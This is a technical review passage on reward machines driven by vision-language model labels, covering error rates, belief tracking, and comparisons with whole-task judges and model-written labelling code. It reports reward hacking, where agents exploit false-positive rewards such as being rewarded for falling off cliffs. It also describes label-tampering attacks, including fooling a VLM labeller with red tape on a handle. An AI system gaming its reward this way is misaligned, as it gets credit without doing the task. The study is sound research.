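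When two words are opposites, the remedy is to ask one positive question and put the negation in the formula. For example, ViPlan's rule for opening a container requires that the container is not open, so the program asks "Is the window open?" and continues only if the answer is "no". Parac and Ardon's instructions to Gemma for generating propositions serve the same purpose by ruling out pairs that negate each other.

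The kitchen has three relevant positions, so it needs two questions, but both can still be positive: "Is the window fully open?" and "Is there any gap between the window and its frame?" With *full* and *gap* for the answers, the rule becomes

G (¬full → ¬burner) ∧ F (¬gap ∧ F outside).

If a model is asked separately whether a window has a gap and whether it is fully open, the correct answers for a half-open window are yes and no. The only impossible combination is a window that is fully open but has no gap. A program can flag a frame that gets those answers or query the model again, and a tracker that maintains a belief over states can give the combination a prior probability of zero.

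Negating a badly chosen proposition in the formula does not fix it. In OGBench-Scene, the experts' only proposition about the window's position is "fully open", so a machine for closing the window has to use "not fully open". That also holds when the window is half open, so the robot could satisfy it by moving the window only part of the way. Oracle labels would not expose the problem, because they would use the same definition.

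The errors of the original question also carry over, with the two rates exchanged:

recall of ¬p = 1 − false positive rate of p,

false positive rate of ¬p = 1 − recall of p.

For the OGBench-Scene drawer, Gemma's recall on "open" was 90% and its false positive rate was about 33%. The derived label "not open" therefore has a recall of about 67% and a false positive rate of about 10%. These errors mostly give credit too early in a task that rewards opening the drawer, but in a task that rewards closing it, the labels miss about a third of the frames in which the drawer is shut.

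## What the labelling errors did to trained policies

When an agent learns with a reward machine, a wrong label can change its reward and can also put the machine in the wrong state, which the policy takes as an input. Li and colleagues trained agents on noisy labels but kept the rewards correct. In RM-VLM, both the reward and the machine state come from the VLM's answers, so labelling errors can teach an agent the wrong behaviour and also give the trained policy the wrong state.

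### How one wrong label changes the objective

The damage depends on the type of task:

| Task | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: open the drawer | ends the episode early and pays for a drawer that is still shut | delays the reward, or withholds it for good if the event is momentary |
| Avoid: never pick up a box | records a violation that never happened | hides a real violation, so the agent can earn the full reward for breaking the rule |
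| Sequence: red box, green box, blue box | moves the machine past a step the agent has not done | holds the machine at a step the agent has already done |
| Repeat: visit three triangles in a loop | can pay for a cycle the agent did not finish | can leave a finished cycle unpaid |

In a sequential task, a labelling error also changes how the machine treats later events. If the VLM falsely detects that the agent has picked up the red box, the machine moves on to the green box, and an agent that collects only green and blue earns the full reward.

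A missed pickup can do more harm. Under Parac and Ardon's design rules for the pickup room, the machine enters a rejecting state whenever the agent takes an object out of order. If the VLM misses the red box and then correctly reports the green one, the machine rejects the run even though the agent did everything right.

### A belief that uses error rates and prior knowledge

Naive tracking acts on every label at once. Parac and Ardon instead keep a state belief, as independent belief updating (IBU) does, but their update also takes into account how often the VLM is wrong and what is physically possible. At each step, the VLM reports a set of propositions L̃. For every set L that might truly hold, the program multiplies two probabilities:

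- P(L | u), the prior probability that L holds while the machine is in state u
- P(L̃ | L), the probability of getting the report L̃ when L holds.

P(L̃ | L) has one factor for each proposition. If the proposition is true, the factor is its recall when the VLM reports it and 1 − recall when the VLM doesn't. If the proposition is false, the factor is the false positive rate when the VLM reports it and 1 − false positive rate otherwise. The program then adds up the products for all sets L that take the machine from u to u′:

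C(u, u′) = Σ P(L | u) · P(L̃ | L), summed over all L for which δᵤ(u, L) = u′.

The new belief in u′ is proportional to

Σ b_{t−1}(u) · C(u, u′), summed over all states u,

and the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The paper works through a small example in the grid world. The task is to reach a red object, so the machine has a starting state and a goal state. Of the 64 cells, 58 are empty and six hold an object, and every object has both a colour and a shape. Recall is 0.9 and the false positive rate is 0.05 for every proposition. The VLM reports "red" and nothing else:

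| What truly holds | Prior | Probability of this report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 58/64 | 0.05 × 0.95⁴ | 0.0369 |
| one of the four green or blue objects | 4/64 | 0.05 × 0.1² × 0.95² | 0.00003 |
| one of the two red objects | 2/64 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ | 0.0024 |

Only a red object moves the machine to the goal. The belief in the starting state is therefore 0.0369 / (0.0369 + 0.0024), or about 0.94, whereas naive tracking would have ended the task.

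When the VLM reports "red" and "circle" together, it has made two false positives if the cell is empty and no errors if the cell contains a red circle. The belief in the goal state is then about 0.84.

Belief in the goal is low after a lone "red" because red objects are rare and a colour cannot occur without a shape. A tracker using only the fact that two of the 64 cells are red would give the goal a probability of about 0.37. Adding the rule that colours and shapes occur together lowers this to 0.06.

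Lasting propositions need a different prior. For each machine state, the designer or a language model answers two questions about every lasting proposition: whether it is true when the machine arrives in that state, and whether a single action could change it at the next step. The answers determine the prior probability that it is true:

| On arrival | Can one action change it? | Prior probability of true |
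|---|---|---|
| true | no | 1 |
| true | yes | 1 − ε |
| false | yes | ε |
| false | no | 0 |

Parac and Ardon set ε to 0.005 in OGBench-Scene. The last row protects the drawer machine from false reports of an open drawer. A locked drawer can't open, so the prior for *open* is zero while the drawer is locked, and the tracker treats any such report as an error. This requires the machine to have a separate state for "unlocked", even when the task description never mentions the lock. Experts wrote the priors for the policy experiments, but Gemma reproduced them in 119 of 120 attempts.

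Once the drawer is unlocked, only repeated reports can raise the belief that it is open very far. Gemma's recall on *open* is 90% and its false positive rate is about 33%. With these rates and ε = 0.005, one report of *open* raises the belief from 0 to about 0.01. Five in a row raise it to 0.55 and ten to 0.99.

That calculation treats the ten reports as independent. With interpolated labels, all ten may come from a single answer, so one wrong answer could make the tracker classify a shut drawer as open.

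### Turning a belief into a reward

Li and colleagues did not specify what reward an agent should receive when the machine's state is uncertain. Parac and Ardon define it through the total reward that the machine has probably paid so far. Let A_t(u) be the expected total up to step t if the machine is now in state u. Averaged over the belief, the expected total is

R_t = Σ b_t(u) · A_t(u), summed over all states u,

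and the agent receives the change, R_t − R_{t−1}. The program has to track A_t separately for each state, because a looping machine can be in the same state after one paid cycle or after three. When the belief is certain, the formula gives the machine's ordinary reward.

In the example with the red object, the goal gives a reward of 1, so R_t is the probability of the goal state. The label "red" alone gives a reward of 0.06, and "red" with "circle" gives 0.84. If later labels contradict an earlier one, the expected total falls and the agent receives a negative reward.

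Apart from discounting, the changes over an episode add up to the final total, so an agent gains little by making the belief swing back and forth. Each fall cancels the reward from the rise before it. The agent can still gain reward from a false positive that later frames never contradict.

RM-VLM also adds a shaping reward, which is extra reward for progress through the machine. In theory, such rewards do not change which policy is best, but the program computes them from the same belief, so they arrive at the wrong time when the belief is wrong.

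### VLM labels compared with oracle labels

To measure how much labelling errors harmed performance, Parac and Ardon trained the same policies with ground-truth labels. They used Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that learns from recorded episodes without acting in the environment. The table gives the share of test episodes that truly succeeded, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Naive tracking | IBU | Full belief | Oracle labels |
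|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, all four tasks | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |
| OGBench-Scene: Open | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| OGBench-Scene: Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| OGBench-Scene: Cube-in-Drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| OGBench-Scene: Cube+Window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: Sequence | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: Logic | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
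| MiniWorld-Pickup: Safety | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: Alternation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

On 11 of the 12 tasks, VLM labels with the full belief did about as well as oracle labels. In the pickup room, three tasks stayed below 0.8 even with perfect labels, so something other than labelling limits those policies.

A small classifier distilled from Gemma's answers labelled the test episodes. In GeoGrid it was more accurate than Gemma itself (100.0% after rounding, against 99.6%), probably because the frames repeat. With ten layouts and 64 positions for the agent, the 46,890 recorded frames contain at most 640 different pictures, so if Gemma mislabels a picture only occasionally, the classifier learns the usual answer. Distillation removes these scattered errors but reproduces consistent ones. In OGBench-Scene, the classifier improved on Gemma's drawer labels (82%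 against 75%) but not on its window labels (58% against 59%).

The exception was Close+Lock, in which the robot has to shut an open drawer and window, then lock both. Parac and Ardon note that only this task requires detecting a closed drawer and window, which Gemma labels least reliably.

The window label cannot be the whole explanation, because Open and Cube+Window also depend on it, and on both tasks the policies matched those trained on oracle labels. Whether positive or negative, the label gives almost no information about whether the window is open, but a very noisy reward may still be good enough if it is higher on average for the correct behaviour. Gemma does label the window "fully open" slightly more often when it is open than when it is not.

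The drawer label is a more likely cause. Most of its errors are false reports of an open drawer, so an agent mostly keeps its credit for opening the drawer but can repeatedly lose credit for shutting it. Parac and Ardon do not test the two labels separately, so this is a guess.

The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. With Flow Q-Learning (FQL), a different offline algorithm designed for continuous actions, the policy reached 0.92 on Close+Lock from the same VLM-based reward. The labels therefore contained enough information to solve the task, even though IQL did not solve it with them. Parac and Ardon conclude that FQL is more robust to labelling errors, but their evidence comes from one task. They do not report FQL with oracle labels, and FQL did worse than IQL on the two cube tasks, at 0.61 against 0.87 and 0.47 against 0.73.

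The comparison between trackers in OGBench-Scene is confounded. The policies with naive tracking and IBU used simpler machines, without extra states such as "unlocked", because those states exist to support the structural prior. The rise from 0.59 to 0.98 on Open therefore reflects a change of machine as well as tracker. The extra states could help by themselves, since they let the agent receive shaping reward for unlocking the drawer. In the other two environments, all trackers used the same machines, but the labels were too accurate to reveal a difference between trackers.

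### Adding noise on purpose

Parac and Ardon made a cleaner comparison by adding errors to perfect labels in GeoGrid. They flipped each label independently with a fixed probability, in both the training recordings and the test episodes, and used the same machine for every tracker. In the Logic task, the agent visits all six objects in colour order. In the Safety task, it visits a red, a blue and a green object in that order and never touches a triangle. The second column shows the share of episodes in which naive tracking ended up with a wrong machine state.

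| Task and flip rate | Episodes corrupted | Naive | IBU | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 0% | 0% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Logic, 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Logic, 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Logic, 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Safety, 0% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Safety, 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Safety, 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Safety, 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

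On Logic, the corruption figures fit the compounding formula well if each episode contains about 30 labels whose reversal would put the machine in the wrong state. An average recorded episode has about 235 labels, so most errors are harmless, but flipping 2% of labels still corrupts nearly half the episodes.

On Logic, naive tracking's success rate nearly matches the share of episodes that stayed uncorrupted, at 84% against 85% for a flip rate of 0.5% and 55% against 54% for a flip rate of 2%. This suggests that the Logic policies had learned the task and failed mainly because they lost track of it during the test. On Safety, the match is looser, at 82% against 89% and 70% against 63% for the same flip rates.

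Parac and Ardon attribute IBU's collapse on Logic to a different cause, its flat prior, which treats every combination of propositions as equally likely. With a flip rate of 2%, IBU still assigns a 2% probability at each step to a proposition that the VLM does not report. In a machine whose goal requires only "red", the belief in the goal would reach 1 − 0.98⁴⁷, or about 0.61, after 47 steps with no report of red. IBU lost some performance on Logic even with no errors, because it still allowed for a few. On Safety, which needs only three visits, it did better than naive tracking at the higher flip rates.

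The full belief needs an estimate of the VLM's error rates, and a small labelled sample may give a poor one. Parac and Ardon therefore repeated the Logic test with the assumed rate set to half or twice the true one:

| True flip rate | Half the true rate assumed | Correct rate assumed | Twice the true rate assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.00 |

Underestimating the noise did no measurable harm, but overestimating it at the 5% level made the belief so diffuse that the agent learned nothing. For this task, a designer unsure of the error rate would do better to guess low, although one task and two noise levels are not much evidence for a general rule.

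A real VLM's errors would probably be harder for the belief to handle than the independent flips in these tests. An independent flip usually affects one proposition for one step, and correct labels follow. It also tends to produce an impossible combination, such as a colour without a shape, which the prior is designed to catch. A VLM that misjudges which cell the agent is in could report both the colour and the shape of a neighbouring object. That report is consistent with the prior, so the belief would incorporate it. The VLM may also repeat the mistake at the next step if the picture doesn't change.

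### False events and hidden events

The injected flips create false events and hide real ones at the same time. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) separates the two effects. It considers an attacker whose only goal is to make the agent fail, and who cannot interfere with training but can tamper with the labelling function's output once the agent is in use. As a baseline for more elaborate attacks, it tampers with labels at random, which also shows what ordinary sensor noise would do.

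The agents had learned three partially observable tasks with correct labels and succeeded every time before the attack. The table gives the percentage of episodes that failed when 10% or 50% of the labelling function's outputs were noisy.

| Environment | False events, 10% | False events, 50% | Hidden events, 10% | Hidden events, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie World | 16 | 55 | 1 | 12 |
| Keys World | 19 | 81 | 10 | 59 |
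| Symbol World | 1 | 7 | about 0 | about 0 |

False events did more damage than hidden ones in all three environments. In Cookie World, hiding half of the outputs mostly slowed the agent down, so that successful episodes took about 43 steps instead of 36. Hidden events can also do serious damage, as they did in Keys World, but the figures there come from a single agent because the others in that group had not learned the task properly.

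Failures were rare in Symbol World, but in every failed episode with false events, the agent went to the wrong symbol instead of running out of time. Nodari explains that a false event at the right moment makes the machine register the wrong goal. The agent then pursues that goal efficiently, and later noise makes no difference because the machine has already changed state. Random noise seldom causes a false event at the right moment, but an attacker could cause one deliberately.

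If a VLM supplies the labels, an attacker might be able to falsify them without access to the software. Gemma's prompt for OGBench-Scene includes the rule that a red handle means a locked drawer, so a strip of red tape on the handle might be enough to produce a false label. Nodari's experiments change the labels directly, so they do not show how easily this would work.

### Agents that exploit false positives

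A learning agent can exploit labelling errors as an attacker would, but without intending to deceive. If it tries actions and repeats those that earned a reward, it will also repeat those rewarded by mistake.

The RM-VLM experiments gave agents little chance to exploit labelling errors. Offline training uses fixed recordings, so the agent cannot seek out new states that the VLM misjudges. Parac and Ardon did train agents online for ten million steps, and these did as well as agents whose classifier had learned from ground-truth labels. But they tried this only in GeoGrid, where the distilled classifier makes almost no errors for an agent to exploit.

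Online training with a less reliable labeller can fail badly. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL zero-shot to judge whether a simulated robot had completed its task. In a task that required fitting a nut onto a peg, the reward from the VLM rose over five training runs, but the agent never completed the task. The VLM often labelled the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object. The VLM assessed whole tasks rather than single propositions, but a reward machine whose last edge depends on one unreliable proposition has the same weakness.

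Older similarity scores have the same problem. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three games with rewards based on how closely their behaviour matched a written instruction. They scored the match with versions of CLIP that they had fine-tuned on annotated expert play, so the models were not zero-shot. A pointer moved to the next instruction once the agent had collected enough reward for the current one, much like a reward machine whose states form a single line.

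In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent was supposed to fetch a key and leave the room, but it received rewards for falling off cliffs. The similarity scores also stayed high when the researchers reversed a recording, negated the instruction or swapped the order of two sub-tasks. The table gives the game scores for agents trained with different extra rewards.

| Extra reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
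|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| bonus for reaching novel states | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| similarity score for the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| the same score with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and the novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, the similarity reward left the agent worse off than no extra reward at all.

Huang and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives. To test this, they damaged a perfect reward in two ways. One version removed a percentage of the rewarded states, and the other added small one-off rewards at the same percentage of places on the map. The added rewards hurt more, but a map contains far more places than sub-goals, so the second version probably introduced many more errors. They also show mathematically that overestimates can raise an upper bound on how far a policy falls short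 of the best one, but a higher bound doesn't mean that the policy is worse.

Their remedy, BiMI, pays at most once per instruction, and only when the score passes a threshold. It then subtracts the frequency with which the previous version of the agent triggered that instruction:

reward = max(1 − frequency, 0) if the score passes the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

An instruction that the model reports as fulfilled on 80% of steps therefore earns a reward of only 0.2. This is somewhat like the prior in RM-VLM's belief, which also gives a report less weight when false reports are common, but this method needs no ground truth to estimate the error rate. However, it also reduces the reward for events that really are frequent. BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid and, combined with the novelty bonus, gave the best result in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In Crafter it made results worse, and every agent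 with a similarity reward scored below the agent with none.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduce false positives by rewriting the question. A second VLM looks at a few labelled demonstrations and at the judge's mistakes, then proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it raises

true negative rate + 0.01 × recall.

The small weight on recall gives priority to avoiding false positives, but it risks producing an instruction that always leads to "no". The researchers therefore run the search ten times and keep the best result. In a task where the robot moves a can, the false positive rate fell from 26.1% to 0%, while recall fell from 100% to 68.8%.

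The zero was measured on the same three demonstrations that guided the search. They show only competent behaviour, but a learning agent will fail in ways that no demonstration contains. The trained policies are better evidence. Agents with the rewritten instructions succeeded more often in several simulated tasks, by up to 40%, and a real robot learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as it did with a hand-defined reward.

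Accepting lower recall does little harm when the VLM judges one lasting result at the end of an episode, because the agent can earn the reward on another attempt. It does more harm in a reward machine that depends on detecting momentary events. If recall were 68.8% for each of three pickups and the errors were independent, the machine would recognise only about a third of the runs in which the agent did everything right.

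## Judging the whole task, or writing labelling code, instead of asking about propositions

Before a VLM can label propositions, someone has to choose them, word a question about each and build a reward machine. RM-VLM also needs an estimate of how often the VLM is wrong about each proposition. Two alternatives avoid much of this work. One asks a model how well the agent is doing at the whole task. The other has a model write the labelling function as code, which then runs without the model.

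### The case for a single judgement

A whole-task judge needs only one sentence describing the task. The designer doesn't have to write a vocabulary of propositions or an automaton, so a missing proposition or wrong edge can't make the objective wrong. Some goals are also hard to break into propositions. Most people can recognise kneeling, but few could list in advance every condition on the knees, feet and balance that separates it from crouching or falling.

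Judging the whole task at once can also work despite errors that would stop a machine. If a VLM misses one of three pickups, the machine may never reach its goal, but a judge that looks at the result may still recognise that the task is done. A judge can also give a graded score at every step, and this dense reward helps an agent that would rarely complete the task by chance.

### CLIP similarity as a reward

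Rocamonde and colleagues provided early evidence for this approach. Their reward at each step was the CLIP similarity between the current image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They trained a simulated humanoid on eight poses and used the first wording they tried for each pose.

The robot succeeded in all episodes at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of episodes at putting its hands on its hips, and in none at crossing its arms or standing on one leg. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The researchers selected each final policy by its CLIP reward, so they needed no ground truth for that choice, whereas RM-VLM did.

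They suspect that the robot's round feet make standing on one leg very hard or impossible. The other two failures are more informative, because a humanoid with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and CLIP apparently could not distinguish the two poses.

Success depended on the version of CLIP and on the images it was given. The robot always learned to kneel with the largest version but never with three smaller ones. Even with the largest, the success rate was only 36% in the simulator's original colours. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera position then raised it to 100%.

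Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a correction for irrelevant details in the picture. The user adds a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let s, g and b be the vectors for the picture, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, each scaled to length 1, and let proj(s) be the point closest to s on the line through b and g. The corrected reward is

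R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖².

The designer chooses α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the reward is the plain cosine similarity, because ½‖s − g‖² = 1 − s · g for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the position along the line matters. If proj(s) lies a fraction t of the way from b to g, then

R = 1 − ½ (1 − t)² ‖g − b‖²,

and a change in the picture that moves s at right angles to the line has no effect on the reward.

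The correction helped in a simple task where a car has to climb a hill, but only after the researchers had drawn the hill with realistic textures. They got all the humanoid results without it, using α = 0. When they tried it on the three failed poses, it did not help, and high values of α made the results worse.

A single picture can show whether a robot is kneeling, but not whether an agent fetched a key before opening a door. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested the CLIP reward on three tasks of the second kind in MiniGrid, a family of grid worlds with keys and locked doors. The agents made no progress on any of them. The researchers blame CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and MiniGrid's abstract images.

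The wording of the sentences may also have contributed. The goal sentences mentioned past events, such as picking up both keys, which the current picture may not show. The baseline sentence said that the agent had not picked up any key or opened any door, whereas Rocamonde and colleagues used a neutral description. Models like CLIP handle negation badly, so the baseline may have been too similar to the goal to be useful.

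### Success detectors and shuffled frames

A VLM that generates text can answer directly whether a task succeeded. Yuqing Du, Ksenia Konyushkova and colleagues explored this in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023). According to Rocamonde and colleagues, Du's team fine-tuned a VLM called Flamingo to judge success but did not train policies on its answers, so it remained unknown whether an agent would learn to exploit its mistakes.

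In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) ask a VLM to estimate progress on a task instead of judging success. They define the value of frame t in an expert video of T frames as t/T, so it rises from about 0 to 1. Simply showing the VLM a video and requesting a completion percentage for each frame fails, because the model tends to return steadily rising numbers whatever the robot does.

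Generative Value Learning (GVL) removes that shortcut by shuffling the frames. The VLM receives the task description, the true first frame as an anchor and 30 frames in random order. It then writes a percentage for each frame, with its earlier answers still in its context. A program puts the frames back in order and calculates the rank correlation between the percentages and the true times. This order correlation is 1 if the percentages rise throughout and about 0 if they are unrelated to time.

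Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, had an average order correlation of 0.74 on RT-1, a collection of real robot demonstrations. Asking about one frame at a time gave −0.08 on a subset of the same data, so comparing frames seems essential, as it was when Gemma had to find the moment of a pickup. On 250 harder household tasks with a two-armed robot, the median correlation was 0.12, and one worked example in the prompt raised it to 0.37.

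GVL can also serve as a success detector, because a VLM has trouble ordering the frames of a failed attempt, which often contains repeated or irregular movements. Ma and colleagues count an episode as successful if its order correlation exceeds 0.5. They compared this with the direct question, using the same VLM, on six simulated tasks:

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
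| Direct question about success | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Direct question, reasoning first | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| GVL, no example | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| GVL, one example | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

The main problem with asking the VLM directly whether the task succeeded is false positives. Its low precision means that many of the successes it reported were failures, although Ma and colleagues interpret the low precision as a bias towards answering "failure". Their next experiment also fits a problem with false positives, because robots that learned by imitating only the episodes the VLM had accepted often did worse than robots that imitated all of them.

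The recall of 0.73 and precision of 0.33 need some caution. The researchers describe 1,000 episodes per task, about half of them successful. With 500 successes, these figures would imply about 1,100 reported successes, which is more than the number of episodes, so they are probably averages over tasks whose success rates varied.

An order correlation also measures something slightly different from success. A robot that moves smoothly through a task but drops the object at the last moment may produce frames that are easy to sort.

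On a real robot, Ma and colleagues used the rise in GVL's value after each action to decide how strongly to imitate that action. In ten trials per task, this improved four of seven tasks, made two worse and left one unchanged. Successes fell from 6 to 4 for opening a drawer and from 7 to 4.67 for removing gears. These two tasks also had the lowest order correlations, 0.09 and 0.19. Ma and colleagues explain that the overhead camera did not show enough detail to judge progress.

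### Whole-task rewards compared with propositions

Parac and Ardon compared both kinds of judge with RM-VLM, using Gemma for all three. For GVL, Gemma estimated progress on the full task from shuffled frames. For success detection, Gemma received the frames in order and had to name the first one at which the whole task was complete, or return −1 if there was none. A third baseline, behaviour cloning, used no reward and imitated the recorded actions. The table gives the share of test episodes that succeeded or, for the Loop task, the number of completed cycles relative to an agent trained on oracle labels.

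| Task | Behaviour cloning | GVL | Success detection | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid: Sequence | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Loop | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| GeoGrid: Logic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| GeoGrid: Safety | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| OGBench-Scene: Open | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| OGBench-Scene: Close+Lock | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| OGBench-Scene: Cube-in-Drawer | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
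| OGBench-Scene: Cube+Window | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: Sequence | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: Logic | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: Safety | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| MiniWorld-Pickup: Alternation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

RM-VLM performed best on every task, usually by a wide margin. The whole-task rewards were hardly better than no reward, since neither improved on behaviour cloning by more than 0.13. They came closest to RM-VLM on Open, where the final picture shows whether the robot has succeeded. RM-VLM also performed best on all four OGBench-Scene tasks with the second learning algorithm, FQL.

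GVL's policies failed even though GVL gives a graded score throughout the episode, so a lack of dense reward does not explain the gap. Parac and Ardon then added GVL's estimate of progress towards each proposition to RM-VLM's reward. Final success rates changed by −0.08 to +0.05, so the machine's own shaping reward was already sufficient.

### Where the advantage comes from

A reward machine divides the task into smaller questions and remembers which parts are finished. Parac and Ardon tested the two functions separately in the grid world by measuring GVL's order correlation on 200 perfect episodes for each test:

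| Task and method | Order correlation |
|---|---|
| "Reach a red object or a triangle", one question | 0.931 |
| The same task, two questions, taking the higher answer | 0.944 |
| "Reach a triangle, then a circle", one question | 0.541 |
| The same task, with visited objects drawn in yellow | 0.878 |
| The same task, split where the VLM detects the triangle | 0.986 |

Splitting the "or" question made almost no difference, since the gap of 0.013 is about the size of the measurement error. Memory made a large difference, because when the agent stands halfway between a triangle and a circle, the picture is the same whether or not it has already visited the triangle. The order of the frames could show whether it has, but GVL shuffles them.

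The yellow markers are a cleaner test of memory than splitting the episode, because they change only what the picture shows about the past. They account for about three quarters of the improvement from 0.541 to 0.986. Splitting the episode restores memory but also turns one task into two simpler ones. If the program ranks every frame of the second part above every frame of the first, the split itself raises the score. With two equally long parts, random answers within each part would then give a rank correlation of about 0.75.

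Memory can't explain all of the policy results. The success detector had access to the history because it received the frames in order, but its policy completed GeoGrid's Sequence task in only 14% of tests. As the success detector, Gemma had to find three visits, check their order and return one number. With RM-VLM, it only had to identify what each picture showed, and a program did the rest without error.

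The Cube-in-Drawer result is harder to explain. A cube in the drawer stays there, so the task needs little memory, and Gemma answered "Is the cube inside the drawer?" correctly in 99.3% of frames. The success detector used nearly the same question, but the policy trained with it succeeded in 2% of tests. One possible reason is that the detector flags at most one frame in an episode of about 1,000 steps, while the machine also rewards progress and gives the policy its current stage. Parac and Ardon do not report how accurate the whole-task answers were, so it is unclear whether wrong answers or a reward too sparse to learn from caused the failure.

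### Fairness of the comparison

RM-VLM had more help than the methods it was compared with. It used expert-written propositions, machines and priors, along with measured error rates and, in two environments, reference images. The whole-task judges received the scene description and the task in one sentence.

The expert machines are probably the least important of these advantages, because Gemma wrote equivalent ones in nearly all attempts. The propositions matter more, because a well-worded question contains human knowledge about how to read the scene.

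In MiniWorld-Pickup, the success detector also received fewer frames than RM-VLM. It used one query per episode, with every eighth frame, while RM-VLM used six queries, each with every frame. The detector therefore never received both of the successive frames between which an object vanishes.

Parac and Ardon did compensate for one disadvantage of the baselines. Where finished sub-goals leave no visible trace, they gave the baseline policies a recurrent network, which can store information from earlier observations. This lets a policy track its own progress, but it can't correct a reward that the VLM has misplaced.

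The choice of tasks also favours reward machines. Most of the 12 tasks involve an order, a loop or a prohibition, which reward machines express easily. They might well lose a comparison on poses like kneeling, since "both knees touch the floor" is not obviously easier to label than the pose itself.

Some whole-task judges are more advanced than the two in the comparison. Parac and Ardon mention *RoboReward* (2026), by Tony Lee, Andrew Wagenmaker and colleagues, which fine-tunes a VLM into a dense reward model for robots. This training needs labelled data, but if the model works on new robots and scenes, its next user could apply it without labels. Parac and Ardon also cite work from 2025 that gives a VLM memory by adapting it at test time, and a system that tracks finished sub-goals with a Bayesian filter, which already resembles a reward machine with a state belief. The comparison included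 none of these, so its results show that propositions beat two simple whole-task prompts with one mid-sized model, but not that they would beat a trained judge with memory.

### Having a model write the labelling function

Labelling code avoids most of the problems with VLM labels. It gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run, and a person can read it to see how it defines "open". If the code is correct, the machine needs no state belief or estimated error rates. Language models can now write the code for each environment, which answers the old objection that a person had to do it.

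In ARM-FM, GPT-4o writes both the reward machine and the labelling functions. It first writes the machine in a fixed text format, from a description of the environment and the task. A second model checks the machine for missing events, unnecessary states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and the first model revises it. A person can replace the second model in any round.

The next prompt contains the finished machine and a list of the data that the code may read. In MiniGrid, this includes the contents of each cell, the agent's position and direction, and the object it is carrying. GPT-4o then writes one Python function for each event, and another critic reviews them. The function for holding a key is

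```python
def has_key(env):
    return env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"
```

In the simplest task, the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The machine gives a reward of 0.2 for the key, 0.3 for the open door and 1 for the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before the door is open, so the agent gains almost nothing by picking it up and dropping it repeatedly.

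GPT-4o also writes a short instruction for each state of the machine, such as "pick up a blue key". The policy receives this text as a vector, so it can reuse what it learned for one key when a new machine involves a different key. An agent trained this way on two tasks solved a third that combined familiar sub-goals, with no further training.

### What ARM-FM achieved and what it needed

Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that ARM-FM earned near-perfect rewards on three harder MiniGrid tasks, while the alternatives, which included a curiosity bonus and a language model acting as the agent, made no progress. In a three-dimensional world modelled on *Minecraft*, their agent learned to collect wood, stone, iron and finally a diamond, while the same algorithm without the machine made almost no progress. The machine also raised success rates on most of the robot-arm tasks they tried. They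 averaged all these results over only three training runs.

The agents received the machine's rewards in addition to the environment's reward for completing the task. An error in the machine could slow learning, but the environment's reward still favoured finishing the task. RM-VLM's agents had no such safeguard because their whole reward came from VLM labels, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

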